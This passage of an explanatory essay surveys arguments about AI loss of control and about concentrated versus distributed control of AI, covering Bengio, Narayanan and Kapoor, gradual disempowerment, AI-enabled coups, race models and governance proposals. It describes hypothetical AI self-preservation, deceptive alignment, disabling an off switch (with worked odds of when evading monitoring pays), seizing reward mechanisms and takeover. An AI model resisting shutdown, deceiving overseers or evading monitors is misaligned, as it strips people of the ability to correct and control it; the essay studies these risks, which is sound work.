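2. Training may give such a system goals that its makers did not intend.
3. A system can achieve most goals more easily if it has more resources and nobody shuts it down.
4. AI systems that do AI research could improve faster than people can find and correct their faults.
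5. The remaining safeguards would fail, and people could not regain control afterwards.

Two groups have debated these premises in detail. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades and think people can keep control of it without drastic measures. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced the scenario *AI 2027*, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Its forecasters expect AI to start improving itself within ten years.

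Unintended goals are possible because developers choose how a model learns, but don't directly write what it will do. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio imagines a developer who gives a system a main goal G and a safety specification S, written in ordinary language and therefore incomplete. If the system can't easily reach G while respecting every reading of S, it will tend to find a reading that permits G, much as a company's lawyers look for profit within the letter of the law. Legislators can close a loophole after a company finds it, but developers may not get many chances to correct S if the system can outthink the best legal team.

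Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program that was meant to win a boat race but learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished. They think such a system would prove useless in the real world before it became dangerous, because companies try new systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. This is a good answer to concerns about systems that misread instructions in obvious ways, but a weaker one to concerns about systems that behave well only during testing, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, so the disagreement is partly about how well such examinations work.

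### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot, if built carelessly, would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, because these would help it play more and better chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a more capable system won't necessarily be kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals tend to share some intermediate ones, including surviving, acquiring resources and keeping their final goals unchanged.

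A system could have a reason to disable its off switch whatever its task is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has a 90% chance of finishing the task if it stays on, and a 20% chance of being turned off by its operators first. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Disabling the switch would raise this to 90%. But if the operators might catch the attempt and shut the system down, trying to disable the switch improves its chance of success only if the chance of being caught is below 20%.

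Good monitoring can therefore make obedience the better choice even for a system with the wrong goal. A system might also have a goal that it can reach in minutes with what it already has, or one that includes deferring to its operators. So instrumental convergence is a tendency among systems that plan ahead, with some exceptions. Capability matters because a later system might be better at hiding its actions. In the example, the system does better by obeying if operators catch half of all attempts to disobey, but better by disobeying if they catch only one in ten.

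Bengio adds two other ways a system could come to protect itself. A few people might deliberately give it that goal because they would welcome being ruled by AI. Or a system might seize control of the mechanism that rewards it, and then need to avoid being shut down to keep that control.

### Could AI improve faster than people can correct it?

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes such recursive self-improvement as neither here yet nor inevitable.

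Bengio thinks AI would only have to match the best human AI researchers for a company to put a vast number of copies to work on AI research. He thinks AI could go from human level to far beyond it within months. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI takes over research.

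More researchers don't guarantee an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build, and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before. Any number of generations would then fit into 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months. If people needed six months to find and correct a fault in the fifth generation, six more generations would arrive before they finished. But if each generation took 10% longer than the last, the fifth would take about 18 months, and people would have more time to correct faults with each generation.

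Narayanan and Kapoor expect the outside world to slow AI progress. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers couldn't safely let them learn from large numbers of mistakes on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive within months, so AI is slow because it learns inefficiently from data, and its efficiency could improve. The comparison shows that driving can be learned without decades of practice, but it doesn't show that AI will soon learn as efficiently as a teenager.

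The two groups are closer on this than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project expects growth to be continuous, though very steep. In a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), both sides agree that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within the next decade. The statement also quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be if recursive self-improvement happens. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays, *At a glance*, summarised early evidence from two case studies as showing that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research.

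### Would ordinary safeguards be enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but think people can prevent it from turning that capability into power. Companies can restrict each system to the access it needs, make its actions reversible, audit it, and install automatic cut-offs. They expect this to work partly because they think there are relatively few real-world tasks at which AI will far outperform people who use AI tools. For example, they predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

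The AI Futures Project sees no reason why human ability should be the limit, because the best human forecasters have improved greatly since the 1980s. It supports these safeguards for AI of roughly human ability, but compares using them against a far more capable system to using a good password against a national spy agency. Spy agencies have excellent computer security, but they still check whether their staff are loyal.

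Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that AI spreads slowly is little reassurance against a sudden loss of control. They accept in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that someone using AI for an attack doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. The same applies to a dangerous system inside the company that built it, because AI companies are the first to use their own models.

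### The gradual route

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its user asked. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of these roles, and competition will push companies and governments to use it.
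3. As this dependence shrinks, people will lose influence over all three.
4. Losses in one area will cause losses in the others.
5. The process could go so far that people could never reverse it.

People influence governments and economies explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think much of their influence is implicit. A government that needs educated taxpayers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs soldiers has to avoid giving orders they would refuse. There has also been a limit on how harmful ideologies could be, because an ideology that destroyed its followers would die out with them. If AI systems could spread an ideology by themselves, that limit would disappear. People may underestimate their implicit influence because they have never been without it.

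Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Their title refers to the "resource curse" that affects many oil-rich countries. A government that lives on oil money can neglect schools and ignore taxpayers, because its income doesn't depend on them. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have the same effect on governments and companies. The effect could even be worse, since an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries, and AI could do much of that work too.

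### One country in the feedback loop

In an invented country of 50 million people, the government raises $500 billion a year. Taxes on people's wages and spending bring in $400 billion, and companies pay the rest. The mechanisms below come from Kulveit and colleagues, but the figures are illustrative.

Companies that let AI make decisions take business from those that wait for human managers. Wages fall as a share of income, as the wage models predict they will if AI can do all the essential work. Employers and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes people even easier to replace. Twenty years later the government raises $1,200 billion from AI companies and only $300 billion from people. It gives everyone a basic income of $20,000 a year, at a total cost of $1,000 billion.

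People may live better than before, but they have less bargaining power. If everyone had refused to work or pay tax in the old economy, the government would have lost 80% of its revenue. It would now lose 20%, and it could respond by stopping the basic income, which would leave it $700 billion a year better off. Money spent on schools no longer comes back as tax on higher wages, so a finance minister has less reason to spend it.

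AI companies use their wealth to lobby for lighter rules and to persuade the public to support them. People increasingly get their news, entertainment and even friendship from AI, which makes it harder for a movement against the changes to form. The government also automates its police and army, which leaves fewer officers who might refuse an order. Better surveillance lets it break up protests early. Elections continue, but voters find it harder to win rules that would protect their jobs or income. Companies then replace more people, and the cycle repeats.

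A basic income makes people more dependent on the government just as they are losing influence over it, so remedies for inequality can differ even when they provide the same income. Shares in AI companies would give people an income that didn't depend on a yearly budget vote, although a government with an automated army could still take the shares.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but can no longer direct the economy or the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

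### How strong is the gradual argument?

The record of oil states supports the claim that governments that need their people treat them better, but there are exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. Pensioners in many democracies receive generous benefits because they vote, although most no longer work. Strong institutions can evidently outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway still depends on its people for nearly everything except oil, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire too. So neither example shows what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

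Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will replace people so completely. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, because unchecked systems will make too many mistakes to be profitable. They also expect change to be slow, noting that electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity noticeably because factories had to reorganise around it. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan again predicted that AI's effects would take decades.

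The objection that AI will change things slowly is weaker against this argument than against the sudden route, because the gradual route could itself take decades. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that AI could have gradual effects at first and still be unlike earlier technologies. Extra time helps only if people use it to protect their influence. But if human checking stays profitable, companies and governments will keep needing people, and the loop may never start.

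The claim that losses of control reinforce one another is also uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the links between the economy, culture and the state can harm people as easily as help them. For example, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both governments and public opinion. But the same links allow voters who still control their government to use it to restrain companies. The outcome may depend on whether voters act before they lose that control. Rivalry between countries makes this harder, because a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't.

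Narayanan and Kapoor consider inequality, concentrated power and damage to democracy more important than an AI takeover. But they think these harms are unlikely to be existential, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether people could recover.

### Why correction would have to fail

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider each pathway and ask why nothing would stop it. A dangerous system is not enough to cause an existential catastrophe, because people have several chances to prevent or limit the harm. The table shows how the main safeguards against a sudden catastrophe could fail.

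| Safeguard | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Alignment (making a system's goals match its makers') | The stated objective leaves out something important |
| Evaluation | Tests miss a dangerous ability, or managers ignore the results |
| Containment | Staff give the system wide access because it is convenient |
| Governance | A company sees the danger but expects its rivals to go ahead anyway |
| Intervention | Warnings come too late, or essential services can't run without the system |
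| Recovery | Survivors lack the knowledge or institutions to rebuild |

Several safeguards give less protection than they seem to if one event can defeat them all. If five safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases. But if the same AI model helps to run all five, and a hidden fault in it disables them all in 1% of cases, they fail together about a thousand times as often.

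Even if all the preventive safeguards failed, humanity might not go extinct. People live in many places and depend on technology to different degrees, so some might survive the collapse of every major institution. Anyone who argues that extinction would follow has to explain what would kill the survivors. Bengio suggests that a system able to use robots for all its physical work would no longer need people, and might remove them so that nobody could ever turn it off.

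Gradual loss of control needs a different explanation, because there may never be a disaster for people to respond to. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegating decisions doesn't make the loss permanent unless people also lose every realistic way of taking those decisions back. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes one way this could happen, which it calls enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves.

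Sienicki and Sienicki combine the two routes in an equation:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and a 95% chance of avoiding every existential outcome if it happens. The risk of an existential outcome through catastrophe is then 0.5%. If there is also a 2% chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe, the total risk is 2.5%, most of it from gradual disempowerment. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a society could become very good at surviving disasters and still leave most of the risk in place.

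Stix and colleagues argue that solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger either. Once AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control, an ordinary malfunction could trigger one. They think society is very unlikely to avoid such a threat forever. This follows if the yearly risk never falls, because a 1% chance each year amounts to a 63% chance over a century, but not if people keep making the systems safer or limit what they can access.

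### What argument alone can establish

These arguments show that people could lose control even if AI isn't conscious and doesn't hate anyone, and they identify the conditions under which this would happen. Nobody can work out by reasoning alone how likely those conditions are, including how often operators would catch a disobedient system or how long a government would respect citizens whose taxes it no longer needed.

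Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements ruled it out. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from events that nobody can predict.

The AI Futures Project replies that the difference is only one of degree, since forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. It cites early March 2020, when some people dismissed a Covid-19 pandemic as too speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions. This example shows that waiting for proof can be harmful, but not that the arguments about AI are correct. People had often seen viruses spread between countries, but nobody has seen an AI system take over.

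Despite this disagreement, both groups say in the Asterisk statement that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They agree that current systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions, and that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. For more capable systems, Narayanan and Kapoor expect other forms of control to help manage AI's effects, while *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

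## Arguments for one controller or many

Even if people can keep control of advanced AI, there are good reasons to worry about having either one controller or many. Spreading control makes it harder for anyone to seize power, but gives more people the means to do enormous damage. Dangerous systems are easier to guard and switch off when control is concentrated, but everyone else then depends on the controller's judgment and goodwill. Two formal models help clarify the drawbacks of moving in either direction, though each leaves out something important.

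### The danger of one controller

A coup needs many soldiers to obey orders and many officials to keep the ministries running. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse.

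They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly fill the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the government later installs. Or a small group could have sole access to a system far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

Commanders who might refuse orders offer some protection against a coup. If, hypothetically, a coup depended on 20 commanders and each independently had a 10% chance of refusing, all 20 would obey only about 12% of the time. If one AI system ran all their units, the plotters would face only one possible refusal. Developers could train that system to refuse illegal orders, but the protection would then depend heavily on whoever could retrain it.

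A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that concentrating power in a few people's hands also makes loss of control to AI more likely, because plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, with few people to supervise it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs reserve the term for cases where a few people gain power with AI's help and use it to disempower most others, and nobody can reverse the result. They think AI could make such power last in several ways. A ruler who no longer needed generals and ministers would have no inner circle to fear. A regime with a growing lead in AI might never face a serious foreign rival. AI could also lock in a regime's values. Regimes have often changed because a leader died or a society's views shifted, but the values built into an AI system would not have to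 change in either case.

Relying on a single controller is risky even if it means well. Governments and companies make mistakes, and people often notice them because a rival did something different and got better results. If a single controller trained every leading system on the same flawed idea of safety, or of a good society, there might be nobody outside with the knowledge or power to correct it.

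Parts of the AI industry are already highly concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI compute. Anyone who wanted to monopolise AI would therefore have few companies to win over or coerce, as would a government that wanted to regulate it.

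### The danger of many

One argument for having few controllers is Bengio's risk of chaos, in which small groups use AI to make weapons or attack computer networks. As algorithms improve, reaching a given level of ability takes less compute, so more people gain access to dangerous systems unless access is restricted. Restrictions that start late would have to cover far more people and would probably be much more intrusive.

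This argument depends on attack being easier than defence. If vaccines, air filters and secure software could stop most attacks at a reasonable cost, there would be less need to limit who has AI. Nobody knows which will be easier, and the answer may well differ between, say, computer viruses and biological ones.

Many controllers may also find it hard to stop developing AI, even if most of them want to. Scientists have managed to stop before. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February. But they were one professional community, whereas AI developers would have to hold back while their competitors, and perhaps hostile states, stood to gain billions of dollars and military advantage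 by carrying on.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how such competition erodes safety. In their model, n teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

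A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The size of μ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 0.5, the least skilled team can beat the most skilled one by taking no precautions while the other takes full precautions. If μ is 5, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

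Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. They begin with teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

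s = μ/(e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of a half and five teams choose a fifth. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

Teams that know only their own capability x choose

s = x/(en − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble because they have little chance of winning otherwise, and strong teams can afford to be careful.

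When every team knows every other team's capability, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. Call this margin Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to be less safe than the leader by more than Δ. That is worth doing until the leader's safety falls to

s = Δ/e

so a leader with a margin of 0.3 over a rival it hates (e = 1) can afford a safety level of only 0.3. If e were 0.5, it could afford 0.6.

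### What rivals know about each other

The table gives the chance of disaster for some sample values, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
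| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |

The surprising result is that the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand relative to each other. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions.

This counts against only some forms of transparency. Developers today know a good deal about their own models, so complete ignorance isn't a realistic option, and the choice is whether they should also know about each other. Such shared knowledge makes little difference to the risk when μ is 2, especially with five teams, but more than triples it when μ is 5 and there are two hostile teams. With two teams, an e of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, full knowledge instead lowers the risk from 78% to 67%.

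The model also concerns what teams know about capability, so a rule that made companies announce how close they were to a breakthrough could have the effect Armstrong and colleagues describe. A rule that made them publish their safety measures would have a different effect, because real companies, unlike teams in the model, have to guess how careful their rivals will be. A company that wrongly thinks its rivals are neglecting safety may neglect it too. Companies also can't keep an agreement to be careful for long if nobody can check it. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements as a way out of the race, but concede that secrecy makes them harder to reach.

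In the model, fewer teams usually means less risk, but extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

In the model, a single team has no rivals to race, so it has no reason to skimp on safety. This makes monopoly look better than it is. When e is 1, the losers consider the winner's success as bad as a disaster, perhaps because they expect the winner to rule them, but the table's percentages still count it as a success. If their fears are justified, the model greatly understates what can go wrong.

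### The unilateralist's curse

The second model involves no rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that mistakes are likely whenever many people can each take a step that affects everyone, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it. In 1859, for example, a wealthy landowner called Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The animals multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

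Imagine that releasing a certain AI model would do more harm than good. Each of n developers wants what is best for the world, but has a probability p of wrongly concluding that release would be beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that none of them makes this mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one does, and releases the model, is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, one developer has a 1% chance of making the mistake. With five developers, the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so the risk that at least one makes it is 4.9%. With 100, the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the risk is 63%, even though no developer has become more reckless or less competent.

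Bostrom and colleagues get larger numbers by assuming that people's estimates of a project's value vary more widely. In one of their examples, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, so with four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. They find that a majority vote does very well under these assumptions. With five such people, the harmful project goes ahead about 58% of the time if each can act alone, but about 3% of the time if a majority must agree.

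People who can't vote on a decision together can still allow for the unilateralist's curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Experienced bidders at auctions do something similar, because they know that the winner is often the person who overestimated the prize the most. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to laws and institutions, though if any one country can still go ahead, national laws leave the same problem between countries.

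The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one party can block something good. If a treaty that would make everyone safer needs 100 countries to ratify it, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has a 63% chance of failing. An agreement to stop developing dangerous AI could face both problems, since one country could prevent it from starting and one could later break it.

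Spreading the power to build AI has different effects from spreading the power to stop it. If five parties can each release a dangerous model, adding a sixth increases the risk that one of them will. If a release needs the consent of all parties, adding a sixth reduces that risk but makes it more likely that one of them will veto a model that would have saved lives.

### When errors are not independent

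Real developers read the same research, hire from the same universities and run similar tests. In a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of their paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge that people's information is often not independent. If all 100 developers always made the same judgment, they would all be wrong 1% of the time, the same as a single developer. If they fell into ten groups of ten that each shared one judgment, the risk of at least one group being wrong would be about 10%. So 63% is too high for 100 developers who think alike, provided 1% is the right figure for each.

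People who think AI is very dangerous are less likely to found AI companies, so those able to release a model may share an optimistic bias. If that bias raised each developer's chance of mistakenly releasing a dangerous model from 1% to 5%, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of five independent developers would do so. A developer whose rival has already released a dangerous model may also reason that releasing another will do little extra harm.

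Correlated opinions make majority votes less reliable. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a society in which nine-tenths of people follow one guru, while the rest follow many different gurus but all agree that the popular one is wrong. The majority's opinion may reflect only one person's judgment while the minority's reflects many, so a rule against acting alone would stop the better-informed side from acting.

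Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks society often manages the curse without anyone having to think about it. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three.

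### What the calculation leaves out

By itself, the formula favours a single controller, because P is lowest when n is 1. But Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone is trying to serve the common good and that a project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out. Neither assumption holds for control over advanced AI. For example, a system that is safe under one government could end democracy under another.

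Adding a chance of abuse can change which number of controllers is safest. In a made-up case, each controller has a 1% chance of making an honest mistake. A single controller also has a 10% chance of using AI to take lasting power, for a total risk of about 11%. Five controllers have a 4.9% chance of at least one mistake, but they watch each other closely enough to cut the chance of a takeover to 1%, so their total risk is about 6%. With 100 controllers, mistakes alone bring the risk to 63%. Other probabilities would favour one controller or a hundred, and nobody has measured the real ones.

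The risk of error also accumulates over time, even under a single controller. A controller that makes 100 dangerous decisions, with an independent 1% chance of error each time, has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong. Concentrating control leaves fewer people who can make a mistake, but it doesn't reduce how often the remaining controller could make one.

The earlier version of the paper adds that a norm against acting alone could help people who are already powerful to work together. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses. Society is better off if each boss is ready to leave the cartel. The later paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. An employee who revealed that an AI company was planning a coup would also be acting alone.

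### A single state project

The most concentrated design is a national project that takes over frontier development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features to make such a project in the United States safer, but takes no position on whether the country should have one.

| Feature | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangers quickly, and can dissent without being punished |
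| Pause protocols | Work stops when risks pass set thresholds or when staff raise an alarm |
| Board oversight | Technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approve or reject major steps |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors check how managers handle risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists follow rival countries and plan for crises, including stolen weights and internal power grabs |
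| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that countries are keeping to future agreements |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how much authority AI systems have when they do AI research |

The first two features are the most detailed. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever the compute behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever the model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would go through a special channel. Hastings-Woodhouse cites as a precedent a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

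Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. The team would have to convince the board that a model was safe before training it, before using it inside the project, and before giving it access to new systems. Approval would require a supermajority of the board. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can make a convincing safety case for very advanced models in time, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

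A single American project would reduce the pressure that American companies put on each other to cut corners. It could apply one set of thresholds for pausing, without the risk that the least careful company would overtake the rest. It would not prevent competition from abroad, though, because other countries could start their own projects, and seeing the United States put everything into one project might encourage them to do so.

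Giving one controller charge of advanced AI would greatly increase the risk of a coup or of lasting rule by a few. Most of the seven features guard against accidents. If a president wanted to use the system against opponents, protection would depend largely on whether the board, the auditors and Congress could in practice refuse someone who also commanded the army.

### An allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and the leading AI companies. Its model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which several allies share the costs under American leadership. Allies would bring money, energy, skilled people and companies such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, which make essential chips and chipmaking machines.

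Belfield compares this partnership with private companies and a purely national project on seven criteria, and ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse. A national project comes first for security, and private companies for feasibility, since they already exist. The rankings are one researcher's judgment, but the reasoning is plausible. A surprise attack or a secret training run would be hard to plan if several governments had to know about it, so the partnership lowers the risk that one government will misuse AI or frighten its rivals into attacking first.

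Adding partners increases the risks of theft and paralysis. More people could leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, was a British citizen when he joined the Manhattan Project. If every partner had a veto, the unilateralist's curse would apply in its blocking form, since one mistaken partner could stop a good decision. Belfield therefore expects the American government to make the final decisions, while the others give advice and can leave if they object. That avoids gridlock but gives up much of the check that the allies were supposed to provide.

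Allies could still influence America by threatening to leave while it needed their chips. The threat would be weaker if the partnership succeeded, because the plan is eventually to bring in the remaining private and national projects, and perhaps to stop selling the most advanced chips to anyone outside it. The plan also assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous data centres. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made those data centres unnecessary.

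### A federal-style balance of powers

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses, with each restraining the others. They start from constitutional law, comparing this arrangement to the separation of powers and to federalism, in which national and local governments each have their own authority. The proposal is based on what AI systems already do, such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan, and doesn't make them legal persons.

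The design covers more kinds of power than the proposals for a central project do. Besides economic and physical power, it includes formal authority and influence over what people know and which stories they believe. There is a good argument for considering all of these together, because a company could meet every safety test for weapons and still gain a great deal of political influence by shaping the news people see. Considering them together lowers the risk that power will build up where no regulator is watching.

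The approach may also blur who is responsible. When a lender's AI system wrongly refuses loans, the lender chose to use it and can pay compensation. If the law treated the system as an actor, the lender would have another excuse. Overlapping authorities can also be slow, which matters little for unfair loans but could matter a lot if a dangerous system had to be stopped within hours. And the approach needs a working liberal democracy, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge, so it does little about a race with a country that lacks one.

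### Defensive decentralisation

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed another approach in a 2023 essay. He called it d/acc, short for defensive (or decentralised, or differential) acceleration. People would speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack and that don't need a central authority to run them, rather than slowing down or speeding up all technology. His examples include air filtration, rapid vaccine development, software that developers can prove secure, and tools that help the public judge whether information is reliable.

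If this worked, it would weaken the main argument for concentrating control. People who are hard to infect, hack or deceive have less need for a powerful protector and are harder for a would-be dictator to subdue. Most of these technologies, unlike a state monopoly, would be worth having even if the worst fears about AI proved wrong.

The danger is that attackers may still have the advantage in some areas after control has been widely spread. Defenders have to close every gap, because an attacker needs only one. If there were ten ways to attack a society, each with an independent 5% chance of being left open, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one was. Defences against pandemics would also do little to stop a misaligned system from taking over the company that built it.

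In January 2025 Buterin suggested supplementing defence with legal liability for harm from AI. If that proved too weak, he suggested giving the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week, and the bodies would have to approve all the chips or none. Many parties could still build AI, but a few could stop them. This would reduce the number of people who could cause a disaster after the alarm is raised, but others could try to seize the bodies' power to shut down the chips.

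### A public research commons

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski proposes a research commons where academics could use powerful models and large amounts of compute to do frontier research without joining a private laboratory. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Konwinski has funded related work himself; Semafor reports that he gave $100 million to the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that funds computer science research.

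Konwinski accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, and he doesn't want unconditional openness. He argues that safety comes from finding and correcting errors, as it did in medicine and aviation, and that this takes many independent researchers. He also objects to companies deciding alone what others may study. He cites an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that could secretly worsen the answers given to users who seemed to be training competing systems.

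A commons would lower the risk that everyone has to rely on a few companies' claims about what their models can do. Its effect on other risks depends on how close its models get to the frontier. If they stay well behind, its researchers can't examine the systems that matter most unless companies give them access. If they catch up, the commons becomes another competitor and another place dangerous knowledge or weights could leak from. Experiments can partly answer the separate question of how much released weights help attackers.

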